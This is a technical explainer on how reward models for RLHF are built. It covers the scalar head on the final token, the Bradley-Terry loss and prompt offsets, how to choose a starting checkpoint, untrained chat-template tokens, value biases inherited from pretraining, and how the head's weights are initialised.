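# Reward Model Architecture: Scalar Heads, Final-Token Scores and Chat Templates

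## What a reward model computes

A reward model is a language model adapted to return a single number for a conversation instead of predicting the next word. The number scores the last response, given everything before it. A higher score means that the people who labelled the training data would be more likely to prefer that response. Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method in three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model, now called the policy, by sampling responses from it and scoring them with the reward model.

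Lambert notes that ordinary fine-tuning on example answers updates a model token by token towards one particular text. RLHF works on whole responses and requires only a way to tell which ones are better, which the reward model provides.

### From a conversation to one number

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary that the software handles as integers. A token is usually a word or a piece of one. OpenAI's GPT-2, which *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) turned into an early reward model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Some vocabulary entries are special tokens, which mark structure instead of representing text a person would write. They mark where the sequence starts, where a message ends, or which positions are padding, the filler that makes all sequences in a batch the same length.

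A chat template turns a list of messages, each with a role such as user or assistant, into one string with special tokens between the parts. The reward model receives only the resulting token sequence, which can differ for the same conversation because model families use different templates.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, turns each token into a vector and then updates the vectors layer by layer. The vector that comes out at a given position is called the hidden state at that position. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used has 36 layers, and its hidden states are 1,280 numbers long. Attention moves information between positions. In GPT-type models it is causal, meaning each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. This restriction follows from the original training task. The model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the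 probabilities of each token given those before it, so it must predict each token without access to that token.

In a reward model, therefore, only the hidden state at the last position can reflect the whole conversation, including how the response ends. Adding a token to the end leaves every earlier hidden state unchanged and creates a new last one.

In an ordinary language model, the hidden state then goes through an output layer, the unembedding, which has one row of weights for each vocabulary entry. In this GPT-2, that is 50,257 rows of 1,280 weights, or about 64 million weights. The layer outputs 50,257 numbers, which a further step converts into probabilities for the next token. A reward model replaces this layer with a single row of 1,280 weights, called the scalar head, and outputs one number. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) writes this as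 a dot product, $r = \phi^{\top} e(x, y)$, where $e(x,y)$ is the last-layer vector for prompt $x$ and response $y$, and $\phi$ is the row of weights. Some reward models also add a bias. The scalar head usually starts from random values, while the backbone (the transformer without its output layer) starts with the weights it learned as a language model. Training then normally adjusts both.

The standard design keeps only one score, though the head can be applied at every position to give a score per token, as some related models do. Lambert's code in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the same book, finds the last token that is not padding and applies the linear layer to its hidden state. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) has the same linear map from a transformer representation to a scalar.

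### The Bradley-Terry loss

Nobody knows the correct score of a response, so a reward model can't be trained on correct scores. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that labellers struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute score, and that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores on synthetic tasks. The training data therefore usually consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response the annotator chose.

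A statistical model from 1952, named after Bradley and Terry, connects such choices to scores. It gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

A linear layer can output any real number, including negative ones, so the next step is to write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, with $r_i$ the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

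$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for weights that make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising, averaged over all pairs, the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice that the annotator made:

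$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the preference probability is $1/(1 + e^{-1.5}) = 0.82$, and the loss is $-\log 0.82 = 0.20$. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the same two scores would give a probability of 0.18 and a loss of 1.70. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, which are the starting values for a model with no information.

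Now add 100 to both scores. The difference between 102.0 and 100.5 is still 1.5, so the probability and the loss do not move. The constant can also be a different one for every prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, write this as $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$, with $c$ any function of the prompt alone. Then

$$r'(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r'(x, y_{\text{rejected}}) = r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}}),$$

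because $c(x)$ appears once with each sign and cancels. Call $c(x)$ a prompt offset. The Bradley-Terry loss cannot tell two reward models apart if they differ only by prompt offsets, and neither can any accuracy figure computed on pairs that share a prompt.

Changing the scale of the scores, unlike shifting them all by a constant, changes the probability. Doubling both scores in the example doubles the difference to 3.0 and raises the probability to 0.95, so the data constrain how far apart scores lie. For a model trained by regression on ratings, shifts matter too, because moving scores away from the rated values raises the loss. But for a model trained only on pairs, a score of 2.0 on its own has no meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, "not an absolute measurement device".

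### What people do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, which means sampling n responses to one prompt, scoring them all and keeping the top one. A prompt offset doesn't affect the choice, because it is the same for every candidate. Whether selection helps depends on how well the model ranks that kind of response. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models for culturally appropriate behaviour and tested them on an outside benchmark, CultureForest. Random selection scored 56.9. The paper's 4-billion-parameter model scored 59.5 when choosing among 8 responses and 60.2 among 16. A general-purpose reward model twice that size did slightly worse than random selection, scoring 56.2 and 55.6.

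Training a policy is the use that gave the model its name. In the set-up of Ziegler and colleagues, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the policy towards responses with a higher value of

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ is the language model it started from, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from $\rho$. The penalty matters because the reward model's scores are only trustworthy on text similar to its training data. A prompt offset raises $R$ by the same amount for every response to that prompt, so it doesn't change the best policy.

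The offset may still make that policy harder to reach. PPO compares the reward with the output of a value function, which predicts at each token the reward still to come, so the value function has to learn the offset too. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cite a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues that learns an offset tied to the prompt template and subtracts it before the policy update.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later algorithm, drops the value function. It samples several responses to one prompt and compares each response's score with those of the rest of its group, so an offset shared by all responses to that prompt cancels if the scores are used raw. Yuan and colleagues instead centre each score on a median from a validation set and pass it through a logistic function to limit extreme values. Because that function is nearly flat at both ends, a large enough offset would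 push a whole group of responses onto a flat part and change the spacing of their rewards, though not their order.

Prompt offsets can seriously distort data filtering if the filter compares scores across different prompts. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to check a very large pool of existing preference pairs. They kept a pair unchanged if the model gave the labelled winner a probability above 0.5; otherwise, language models judged it again. Each check compares two responses to the same prompt, so the offset cancels.

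Adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores can change the output of a filter that pools responses to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Suppose prompt A's two responses score 3 and 1, and prompt B's score 2 and 0. A filter that keeps the top two takes one response from each prompt. Adding 4 to both of B's scores leaves the loss unchanged, but the filter then keeps only B's responses.

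Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured an effect of this kind on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. They pooled four responses per prompt, scored them with each of six open reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and kept the 30 percent that each model scored highest. The kept sets had a mean helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for responses chosen at random. Then they subtracted from each score the mean score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This subtracts the same amount from every score for a given prompt, so rankings within a prompt stay the same. Between 23 and 50 percent of the kept responses changed, and mean helpfulness fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

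On HelpSteer, the prompt offsets evidently carried information about which prompts had good answers, so removing them did not simply remove noise. This is a little surprising, because the loss leaves the offsets free. They may not be informative on other datasets. On a successor dataset, HelpSteer2, human ratings hardly vary from prompt to prompt, yet differences between prompts account for 34 to 64 percent of the variance in the same six models' scores. For a related reason, a fixed cut-off transfers poorly between datasets. A threshold set to keep 30 percent of one half of HelpSteer kept 46 to 60 percent of HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. It is unclear how much any of this matters for a model trained on the filtered data. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained policies on data filtered with and without the subtraction and found no detectable difference between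 them.

### How the design settled

The scalar design for language models has changed little since 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues put a randomly initialised linear function on the final embedding output of GPT-2 and asked labellers to pick the best of four continuations. Their loss uses the four-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula, which divides the exponential of the chosen score by the sum of the exponentials of all four. As in the two-way version, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. For tasks such as continuing a text in a positive tone, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a policy whose output people preferred to the original model's 86 percent of the time.

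Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, moved to comparing pairs of summaries and to larger models in the style of GPT-3. They started the reward model from a language model already fine-tuned to write summaries and added a randomly initialized linear head. The reward applied to the entire summary, with none at intermediate tokens. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, and those of a model ten times larger, trained only on examples, 43 percent of the time.

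*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, applied the design to general instructions. Its reward model is a fine-tuned GPT-3 with the unembedding layer replaced by a scalar output. Labellers ranked 4 to 9 responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Shuffling those pairs into one dataset made the model overfit in a single pass, so Ouyang and colleagues kept all pairs from one prompt in the same batch, which also meant running the model only once per response. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for a 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save compute and partly because training at the larger size could be unstable. In a cross-validation experiment, reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by labellers whose data they had trained on and 69.6 percent of those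 made by other labellers. Labellers agreed with one another at about the same rate, 72.6 percent.

All three groups also had to choose a zero for their scores, because the loss does not determine one. Ziegler and colleagues scaled scores to mean 0 and variance 1 over the original model's outputs. Stiennon and colleagues set the mean score of the human reference summaries to 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations. Each shift adds the same constant to the scores for every prompt, so it does not remove offsets that differ between prompts.

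Recent scalar models use the same method with different training data. In 2025, Liu and colleagues released eight of them, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and built on the Llama and Qwen3 model families. They trained the models using only the Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million curated pairs, and they attribute the gains to the scale and curation of the data. They also compared reward models built on one 27-billion-parameter base and found that variants with modified losses did worse on average than the plain original, but they warn against generalising from that one series.

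Yuan and colleagues followed in September 2026 with reward models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, each with a linear head on the last non-padding token. They also ran a comparison that shows how much the training pairs matter. They trained the same policy, Qwen3-4B, once against their own 4-billion-parameter reward model and once against the Skywork model of the same size, also built on Qwen3. The policy's score on CultureForest rose from 56.2 to 57.6 with their model and fell to 24.0 with Skywork's.

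## Choosing the starting checkpoint

The backbone of a reward model comes from an existing language model, which developers often publish as several checkpoints saved at different stages of training. A pretrained base model has only learned to continue text. A supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model has also learned to imitate example conversations formatted with a chat template. A fully instruction-tuned model has had further training on preferences or rewards. All of them accept a scalar head, whose initial weights are a separate choice.

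The main reason to start from a base model is control. It has no fixed template and no habits of tone or refusal from a chat developer, so the preference data have more influence on the result. But it must also learn from those data how a conversation is laid out. An SFT model already handles roles and turns. It is usually also the model that reinforcement learning starts from, so the reward model and the policy begin with the same knowledge. An instruction-tuned model tends to be the most capable of the three, but it keeps whatever its developer trained into it.

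Developers have moved towards starting reward models from checkpoints later in training. Ziegler and colleagues started from plain GPT-2 in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues from an SFT summariser in 2020. Meta's Llama 2 team started from chat checkpoints in 2023, reasoning that a reward model should know what the chat model knows, since a knowledge gap could make it favour hallucinations. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes an SFT start as standard for a first reward model, and notes that some developers later retrain from a policy that RLHF has already improved. Many recent open models start from instruction-tuned checkpoints. Liu and colleagues used the Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 for their Llama-based models, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) used instruction-tuned Qwen3 and Llama 3.1.

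### How much the start changes accuracy

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, varying the starting model, the preference data, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. They tested the models on their own benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five domains, the reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing is right 25 percent of the time. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Its score depends on whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and on whether the gap between right and wrong exceeds the spread among the right answers.

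Several of the starting models derive from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Base. The Allen Institute for AI trained the Tulu 3 models from it in three successive stages: SFT, direct preference optimization (DPO), and reinforcement learning (RL). DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from the same base by a different process. The table shows the best run from each starting model. All of these runs used the same mixture of about 270,000 Tulu pairs and 80,000 Skywork pairs.

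| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B Base | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu 3 8B DPO | Tulu 3 8B RL | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 7B Base | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 72.0 | 73.3 | 75.2 | 76.4 | 74.3 | 69.9 | 74.7 |
| Precise instructions | 36.2 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 40.0 | 44.4 | 36.2 | 44.4 |
| Math | 61.2 | 57.9 | 62.8 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 68.3 | 71.6 |
| Safety | 82.7 | 89.8 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 89.6 | 83.1 | 79.8 |
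| Focus | 83.2 | 88.9 | 85.5 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| Ties | 54.1 | 60.6 | 64.0 | 62.8 | 76.4 | 71.1 | 87.6 |
| Average | 64.9 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 72.8 | 68.2 | 73.3 |

Every reward model trained from a post-trained checkpoint beat the one trained from its base model. Starting from Instruct instead of Base added 7.9 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen. About half of each gain comes from the Ties domain, which has only 102 prompts. Over the other five domains, the gains shrink to 5.1 and 2.7 points, which is still a fair amount for a choice that requires no extra training compute.

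Particular skills also seem to carry over from the starting model. The Qwen-based reward models do best at math, as Qwen's chat models do. A reward model trained from Tulu's DPO checkpoint scores almost four points lower on Safety than one trained from the SFT checkpoint, but higher in most other domains. Malik and colleagues report that this matches the Tulu models' own abilities.

Half-point differences in the table mean little, because each column is the best of several runs, picked by its score on this same benchmark. The ranking also depends on the training data. Reward models trained only on the Tulu pairs scored 63.7 when started from Qwen Instruct and 63.5 when started from Tulu SFT. With only the Skywork pairs, Tulu SFT was ahead, 66.7 to 64.5. Qwen Instruct clearly leads Tulu SFT only when training uses both datasets.

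### Reward model and policy from different lineages

The most accurate reward model was a poor choice for training a policy. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. They scored the results on nine tasks, on which the policy averaged 54.1 before PPO. They also used the reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from the same Tulu model. In the table, each range covers several reward models trained with different settings.

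| Reward model started from | Preference pairs | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 64.8–68.7 | 51.7–52.4 | 59.8–59.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8–60.0 | 48.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu only | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
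| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The reward models built on Llama Instruct were the best at picking among finished responses. As a training signal for PPO, they did worse than every Tulu-based model in the table, including one that scored only 49.8 on the benchmark. Training with the top scorer, at 72.9, raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. A control model that Malik and colleagues trained on deliberately flipped labels scored 21.9 on the benchmark, worse than random guessing, and left the policy at 54.2. The gap persisted when they repeated the Llama runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

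Why this happens is less clear. One guess is that the reward model's errors on unfamiliar text may do more harm under PPO, which pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates, whereas best-of-16 only chooses among responses that the Tulu model writes anyway. The comparison swaps one whole checkpoint for another, so it cannot show which difference between them matters.

The comparison also covers only one model family, since Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base and share a tokenizer. Malik and colleagues left out reward models with other tokenizers because they are complicated to connect to the policy. The software has to turn each response back into text and render it again in the other model's format. It is therefore still an open question how a Qwen-based reward model would do with a Llama-based policy. Sharing a family doesn't guarantee a good result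 either. The Skywork reward model that made Yuan and colleagues' policy worse was built on Qwen3, as was the policy.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading its checkpoint. For PPO, that means applying the recipe to the SFT model that the policy will start from. For best-of-n selection, their results support using the most accurate reward model.

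### Template tokens that never had any training

A base model may also have had little or no training on the special tokens in a chat template, a problem that an accuracy table does not reveal. A developer may reserve vocabulary entries for these tokens before pretraining starts, but the pretraining text may rarely or never include them. New special tokens added to an existing model start out untrained. In many templates, the last token, where the score is read, is one of these special tokens, the end marker.

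A model starts processing a token by looking up its input embedding, a row of learned weights that becomes the starting vector at that position. Training adjusts this row only when the token occurs in the text, so the row for a token that never occurred still holds its initial random values or something close to zero. Attention at that position then gathers information from the conversation using queries computed partly from this meaningless vector, and the scalar head computes its score from the result.

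Training the reward model may repair much of this. The end marker closes every training sequence, so its embedding row is updated at every step, and the layers above can adapt to its vector, which is the same in every sequence. But the row itself changes slowly. Adam-type optimisers move a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 1,000 steps at 0.000003, one of the rates Malik and colleagues used, shift each weight by about 0.003 at most. In many set-ups the row doesn't change at all, because low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to save memory, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, which usually don't alter the embeddings.

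Starting from an instruction-tuned checkpoint normally avoids the problem, but the exact token is worth checking. Suppose a template uses a marker only to close assistant messages, and each fine-tuning conversation had one such message. The model learned to produce the marker, but nothing came after it, so no prediction depended on it as an input. Its input embedding may be untrained even though the model ends its messages correctly. A marker that also closes user messages doesn't have this weakness.

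*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) gives two ways to find under-trained tokens from the weights alone. The first compares rows of the output layer. During pretraining, a token that is never the correct next token only has its probability pushed down, so the rows of all unused tokens drift in a similar direction. The check measures how close the rows for the template's tokens are to those of tokens known to be unused, such as numbered placeholders. The second check measures the length of each template token's input embedding and needs no list of known unused tokens. If pretraining used weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, the embeddings of unused tokens approach zero.

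In models that use one matrix for both input and output, both checks examine the same rows. If the matrices are separate, the input check is more relevant to a reward model, which discards the output layer. Without weight decay, an unused row may keep an ordinary length, so it helps to compare the row with the placeholders in the input check too.

If a token fails, the simplest remedy is to start from an SFT or instruction-tuned model and keep its template. Someone who wants to keep a base model can first fine-tune it on conversations that use the intended template and include text after the end marker. With LoRA, the special tokens' embedding rows must be trainable and included in the saved model. Another option is to initialize a new token's embedding row with a copy of a well-trained token's row, such as that of the base model's end-of-text marker. Alternatively, the template can use ordinary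 words to mark roles and end with the end-of-text marker.

None of this evidence shows how many points a reward model loses by starting with an untrained marker. Untrained markers could account for part of the gap between base and instruction-tuned starting checkpoints in the RewardBench 2 experiments, but those runs also differ in everything else that post-training changes.

### Values inherited from pretraining

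Training on preference data does not fully erase what a reward model inherits from its starting model. The most detailed evidence comes from Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had ten leading open reward models, built on Google's Gemma 2 or on Llama 3 models, score single words as answers to 54 questions. Half the questions asked for the best thing in some form, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half asked for the worst.

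They sorted the words with a dictionary that psychologists have validated for two broad kinds of value: agency, which covers individual goals (words like freedom, success and ability), and communion, which covers relationships (words like love, family and friendship). When the words were answers to the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions. The effects were of medium size, with a Cohen's d (the difference between groups in units of their standard deviation) of 0.40 to 0.43.

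Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for Gemma-based models. They averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

Different training data could explain such a pattern, so Christian and colleagues looked for it in the language models themselves. They found the same split in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to the words, both in the instruction-tuned versions and in the pretrained ones. They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective $R$ from the previous section satisfies $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

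$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is a prompt offset. Put Gemma in the place of $\rho$ and Llama in the place of $\pi$, and the formula gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Christian and colleagues weighted each token by the average probability the two models give it, to remove junk tokens that neither would write. Out of about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" came first and "Love" second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

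They then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using identical settings and data. On about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then settled without closing. On a second dataset, they varied the number of training pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. The source of the data made little difference, but more data reduced the gap between Gemma and Llama, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate it. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and its gap with the Llama model remained even at 106,000 pairs.

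This is good evidence that the starting model affects the scores, but weaker evidence about how much the effect matters. One-word answers are very different from what a reward model normally scores, although Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in answers of several tokens. They trained with LoRA, and full fine-tuning might remove more of the starting model's influence. They also inferred the effect on policies from the top-scoring words and did not train policies to measure it. Developers also now train on much larger sets than 106,000 pairs. Two reward models from another group still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training was designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values as well.

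Malik and colleagues found a related effect on full-length responses. They compared how different reward models ranked responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked responses from their own starting model, or its close relatives, somewhat higher than other reward models did. The effect remained when they separated the reward models by training data. A developer who uses one reward model to compare policies from several families should expect it to slightly favor policies from the family it was trained from.

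Benchmark scores are a poor guide to biases of this kind. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) compared benchmark rankings with measures of social bias across 24 models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. Higher-ranked models tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion more often (rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.52), but they tended to avoid gender stereotypes less often (−0.37). The study does not separate the influence of the starting checkpoint from that of the preference data, so its results don't show which checkpoint to pick. They do suggest testing a finished reward model for the biases that matter in its intended use.

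### Size and encoder backbones

Larger backbones generally score better, with diminishing returns. Nikulkov trained standard reward models on 90 percent of an 80,000-pair Skywork dataset and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose from 83.9 percent with Qwen3 0.6B to 90.3 percent with Qwen3 4B. The 8B version did no better, and the 32B version reached 93.5 percent. Llama 3.1 8B got 92.6 percent, closer to Qwen3 14B than to Qwen3 8B.

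Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million pairs and saw a similar difference between model families. Averaged over seven benchmarks, their Qwen3 models scored 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2 at 1.7 billion and 79.3 at 8 billion, while their 8B Llama model scored 85.8. The 1.7B model also beat the best earlier 70B reward model, which averaged 73.8, so better data made up for a roughly fortyfold difference in size. They did not train a 70B model because of training costs and the practicalities of deployment.

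A starting checkpoint's training stage can matter as much as its size. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, going from Llama 8B Instruct to 70B Instruct raised the benchmark score from 72.8 to 76.1. Starting the 8B model from Instruct instead of Base raised its score by more than twice as much. The 8B Instruct start also scored slightly higher than Tulu 3 70B SFT, which reached 72.2.

Encoder-only models are an alternative that needs much less compute. They learn by filling in masked words instead of predicting the next one, and their attention runs in both directions, so any position can reflect the whole conversation. Newer encoders have had far more training than the original BERT of 2018. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), for example, introduced ModernBERT, which was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) reports that encoder reward models with as few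 as 400 million parameters are competitive with models more than 175 times larger on reasoning and safety preferences.

These encoders do worse on conversation. The paper suggests this is probably because they never had the supervised fine-tuning that larger chat models receive. The project also did not produce a single model that performed well in every domain. An encoder is therefore better suited to a narrow, high-volume task, such as filtering responses for safety, than to general chat.

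## Attaching the scalar head

Once a developer has picked a checkpoint, replacing its output layer with a scalar head takes little code. For a hidden state of $d$ numbers, the head computes

$$r = w \cdot h + b = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b,$$

where $h$ and $w$ are vectors of length $d$ and $b$ is a single number, the bias. Lambert's example code includes a bias, while the standard Llama and Qwen classes in Hugging Face's Transformers library leave it out. The choice makes no difference to training on preference pairs, because the bias cancels like any other constant and the loss never changes it.

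The same layer goes by several names. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a value head and a reward head. Both turn $d$ numbers into one, but a value head is trained with squared error to predict future reward, while a reward head is trained on comparisons. A layer named `v_head` in a checkpoint could be either.

### The sizes in an 8B model

Llama 3.1 8B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Its output layer therefore has 128,256 × 4,096 = 525,336,576 weights, about 6.5 percent of the model's 8.03 billion. Replacing that layer with a scalar head, which has 4,096 weights, leaves about 7.5 billion parameters, nearly all of them in the backbone. In 16-bit precision, the output layer takes up about 1.05 gigabytes and the scalar head 8 kilobytes. If a reward model of this type still has 8.03 billion parameters, its file probably still contains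 the unused output layer.

In smaller models, replacing the output layer with a scalar head often doesn't reduce the number of weights. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, uses the same matrix to look up input embeddings and to produce outputs, so the matrix has to stay. The replacement still saves computation, because a language model that computes its outputs at every position of a 2,000-token conversation produces about 257 million numbers, while a reward model needs only one.

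### Starting values

The checkpoint has no weights for the new layer, so they usually start out random. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues with open models. They draw the starting weights from a normal distribution with mean 0, written as $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/\sqrt{d+1})$. The second entry is usually the variance, but here it is almost certainly the standard deviation. Huang and colleagues say the original paper's $1/(d+1)$ is a typo, but the two formulas agree if $1/(d+1)$ is the variance and $1/\sqrt{d+1}$ is the standard deviation.

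The size of the resulting scores points the same way. For $d = 4{,}096$ the standard deviation of each weight is $1/\sqrt{4097} = 0.0156$. The score of a fixed hidden state is then a sum of 4,096 independent random terms, and over many random heads its standard deviation is

$$\mathrm{sd}(w \cdot h) = \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{d+1}}.$$

In Llama-type models, a final normalisation layer scales the hidden state so that its entries have a root mean square of 1, then multiplies them by learned gains. If we ignore the gains, $h$ has length $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, and the initial scores have a standard deviation of 64 × 0.0156 = 1.00. If $1/\sqrt{d+1}$ were the variance of the head's initial weights instead of their standard deviation, the scores would have a standard deviation of 8.

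Other common defaults also give a spread near 1. Transformers draws new weights for a Llama model with a standard deviation of 0.02, which gives a spread of 1.28. PyTorch's ordinary linear layer, which Lambert's code uses, draws them uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{d}$ and $1/\sqrt{d}$, for a spread of 0.58.

The scores of the two responses in a pair differ by less than this because their hidden states are usually similar. With a cosine similarity of 0.9, the score difference has a standard deviation of about 0.45 under Huang and colleagues' rule. The average initial loss is then 0.72, just above the 0.69 for equal scores. With the eightfold spread, the average initial loss would be about 1.6. A first logged loss far above 0.7 is a reason to check the head's initial weights and the length of the hidden-state vectors.

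### Why the backbone has to do the work

A linear head adds up the entries of the hidden state with fixed weights. It cannot make the meaning of one entry depend on another. Suppose one entry, $a$, is +1 when the user asked for a short answer and −1 when the user asked for a long one. Another entry, $c$, is +1 when the response is short and −1 when it is long. The better response is the one where $a$ and $c$ match. With the score $w_1a + w_2c$, the first user's preference requires

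$$w_1 + w_2 > w_1 - w_2, \quad\text{so } w_2 > 0,$$

and the second user's preference requires

$$-w_1 - w_2 > -w_1 + w_2, \quad\text{so } w_2 < 0.$$

No weights satisfy both. But if an earlier layer has computed the product $ac$, the head can get the answer by putting a single positive weight on it.

This is why training only the head differs so much from training the whole model. With the backbone frozen, each preference pair reduces to a fixed vector, $\Delta h = h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}$, and the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(w \cdot \Delta h)$, which is logistic regression with 4,096 weights. Training takes little compute, because the backbone processes each response only once, and the loss has no bad local minima. But the head can only reweight what the language model already represents at that position, and the model learned that representation for predicting the next token.

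When the backbone trains too, the loss reaches it through the head. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice, the gradients at the two hidden states are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{\text{chosen}}} = -(1-p)\,w, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{\text{rejected}}} = (1-p)\,w.$$

Each update therefore changes the backbone so that chosen responses move along $w$ and rejected ones move against it. A random $w$ is a good enough starting direction because the backbone can learn to represent quality along it.

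The head may stay close to its random starting weights. Huang and colleagues trained on 92,858 pairs in batches of 64, which is about 1,450 steps, with a learning rate that began at 0.000003 and fell along a cosine curve. Over that run, an Adam-type optimiser can move each weight by roughly 0.002, compared with a typical starting size of 0.0156 at this width. The direction of $w$ therefore turns by 8 degrees at most, but a small coordinated change across 4,096 weights can still shift scores by several points.

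Some options fall between a linear head and a fully trained backbone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* mentions a value head with a hidden layer of 256 units, which has about a million parameters at this width and could compute the product $ac$ itself. *HSRM* (2026) puts a two-layer transformer with about 2 million parameters between a generating model's hidden states and a linear readout. Both still depend on what the hidden states contain. The accuracy lost by training only the head has to be measured on each checkpoint, because it can't be derived from the algebra.

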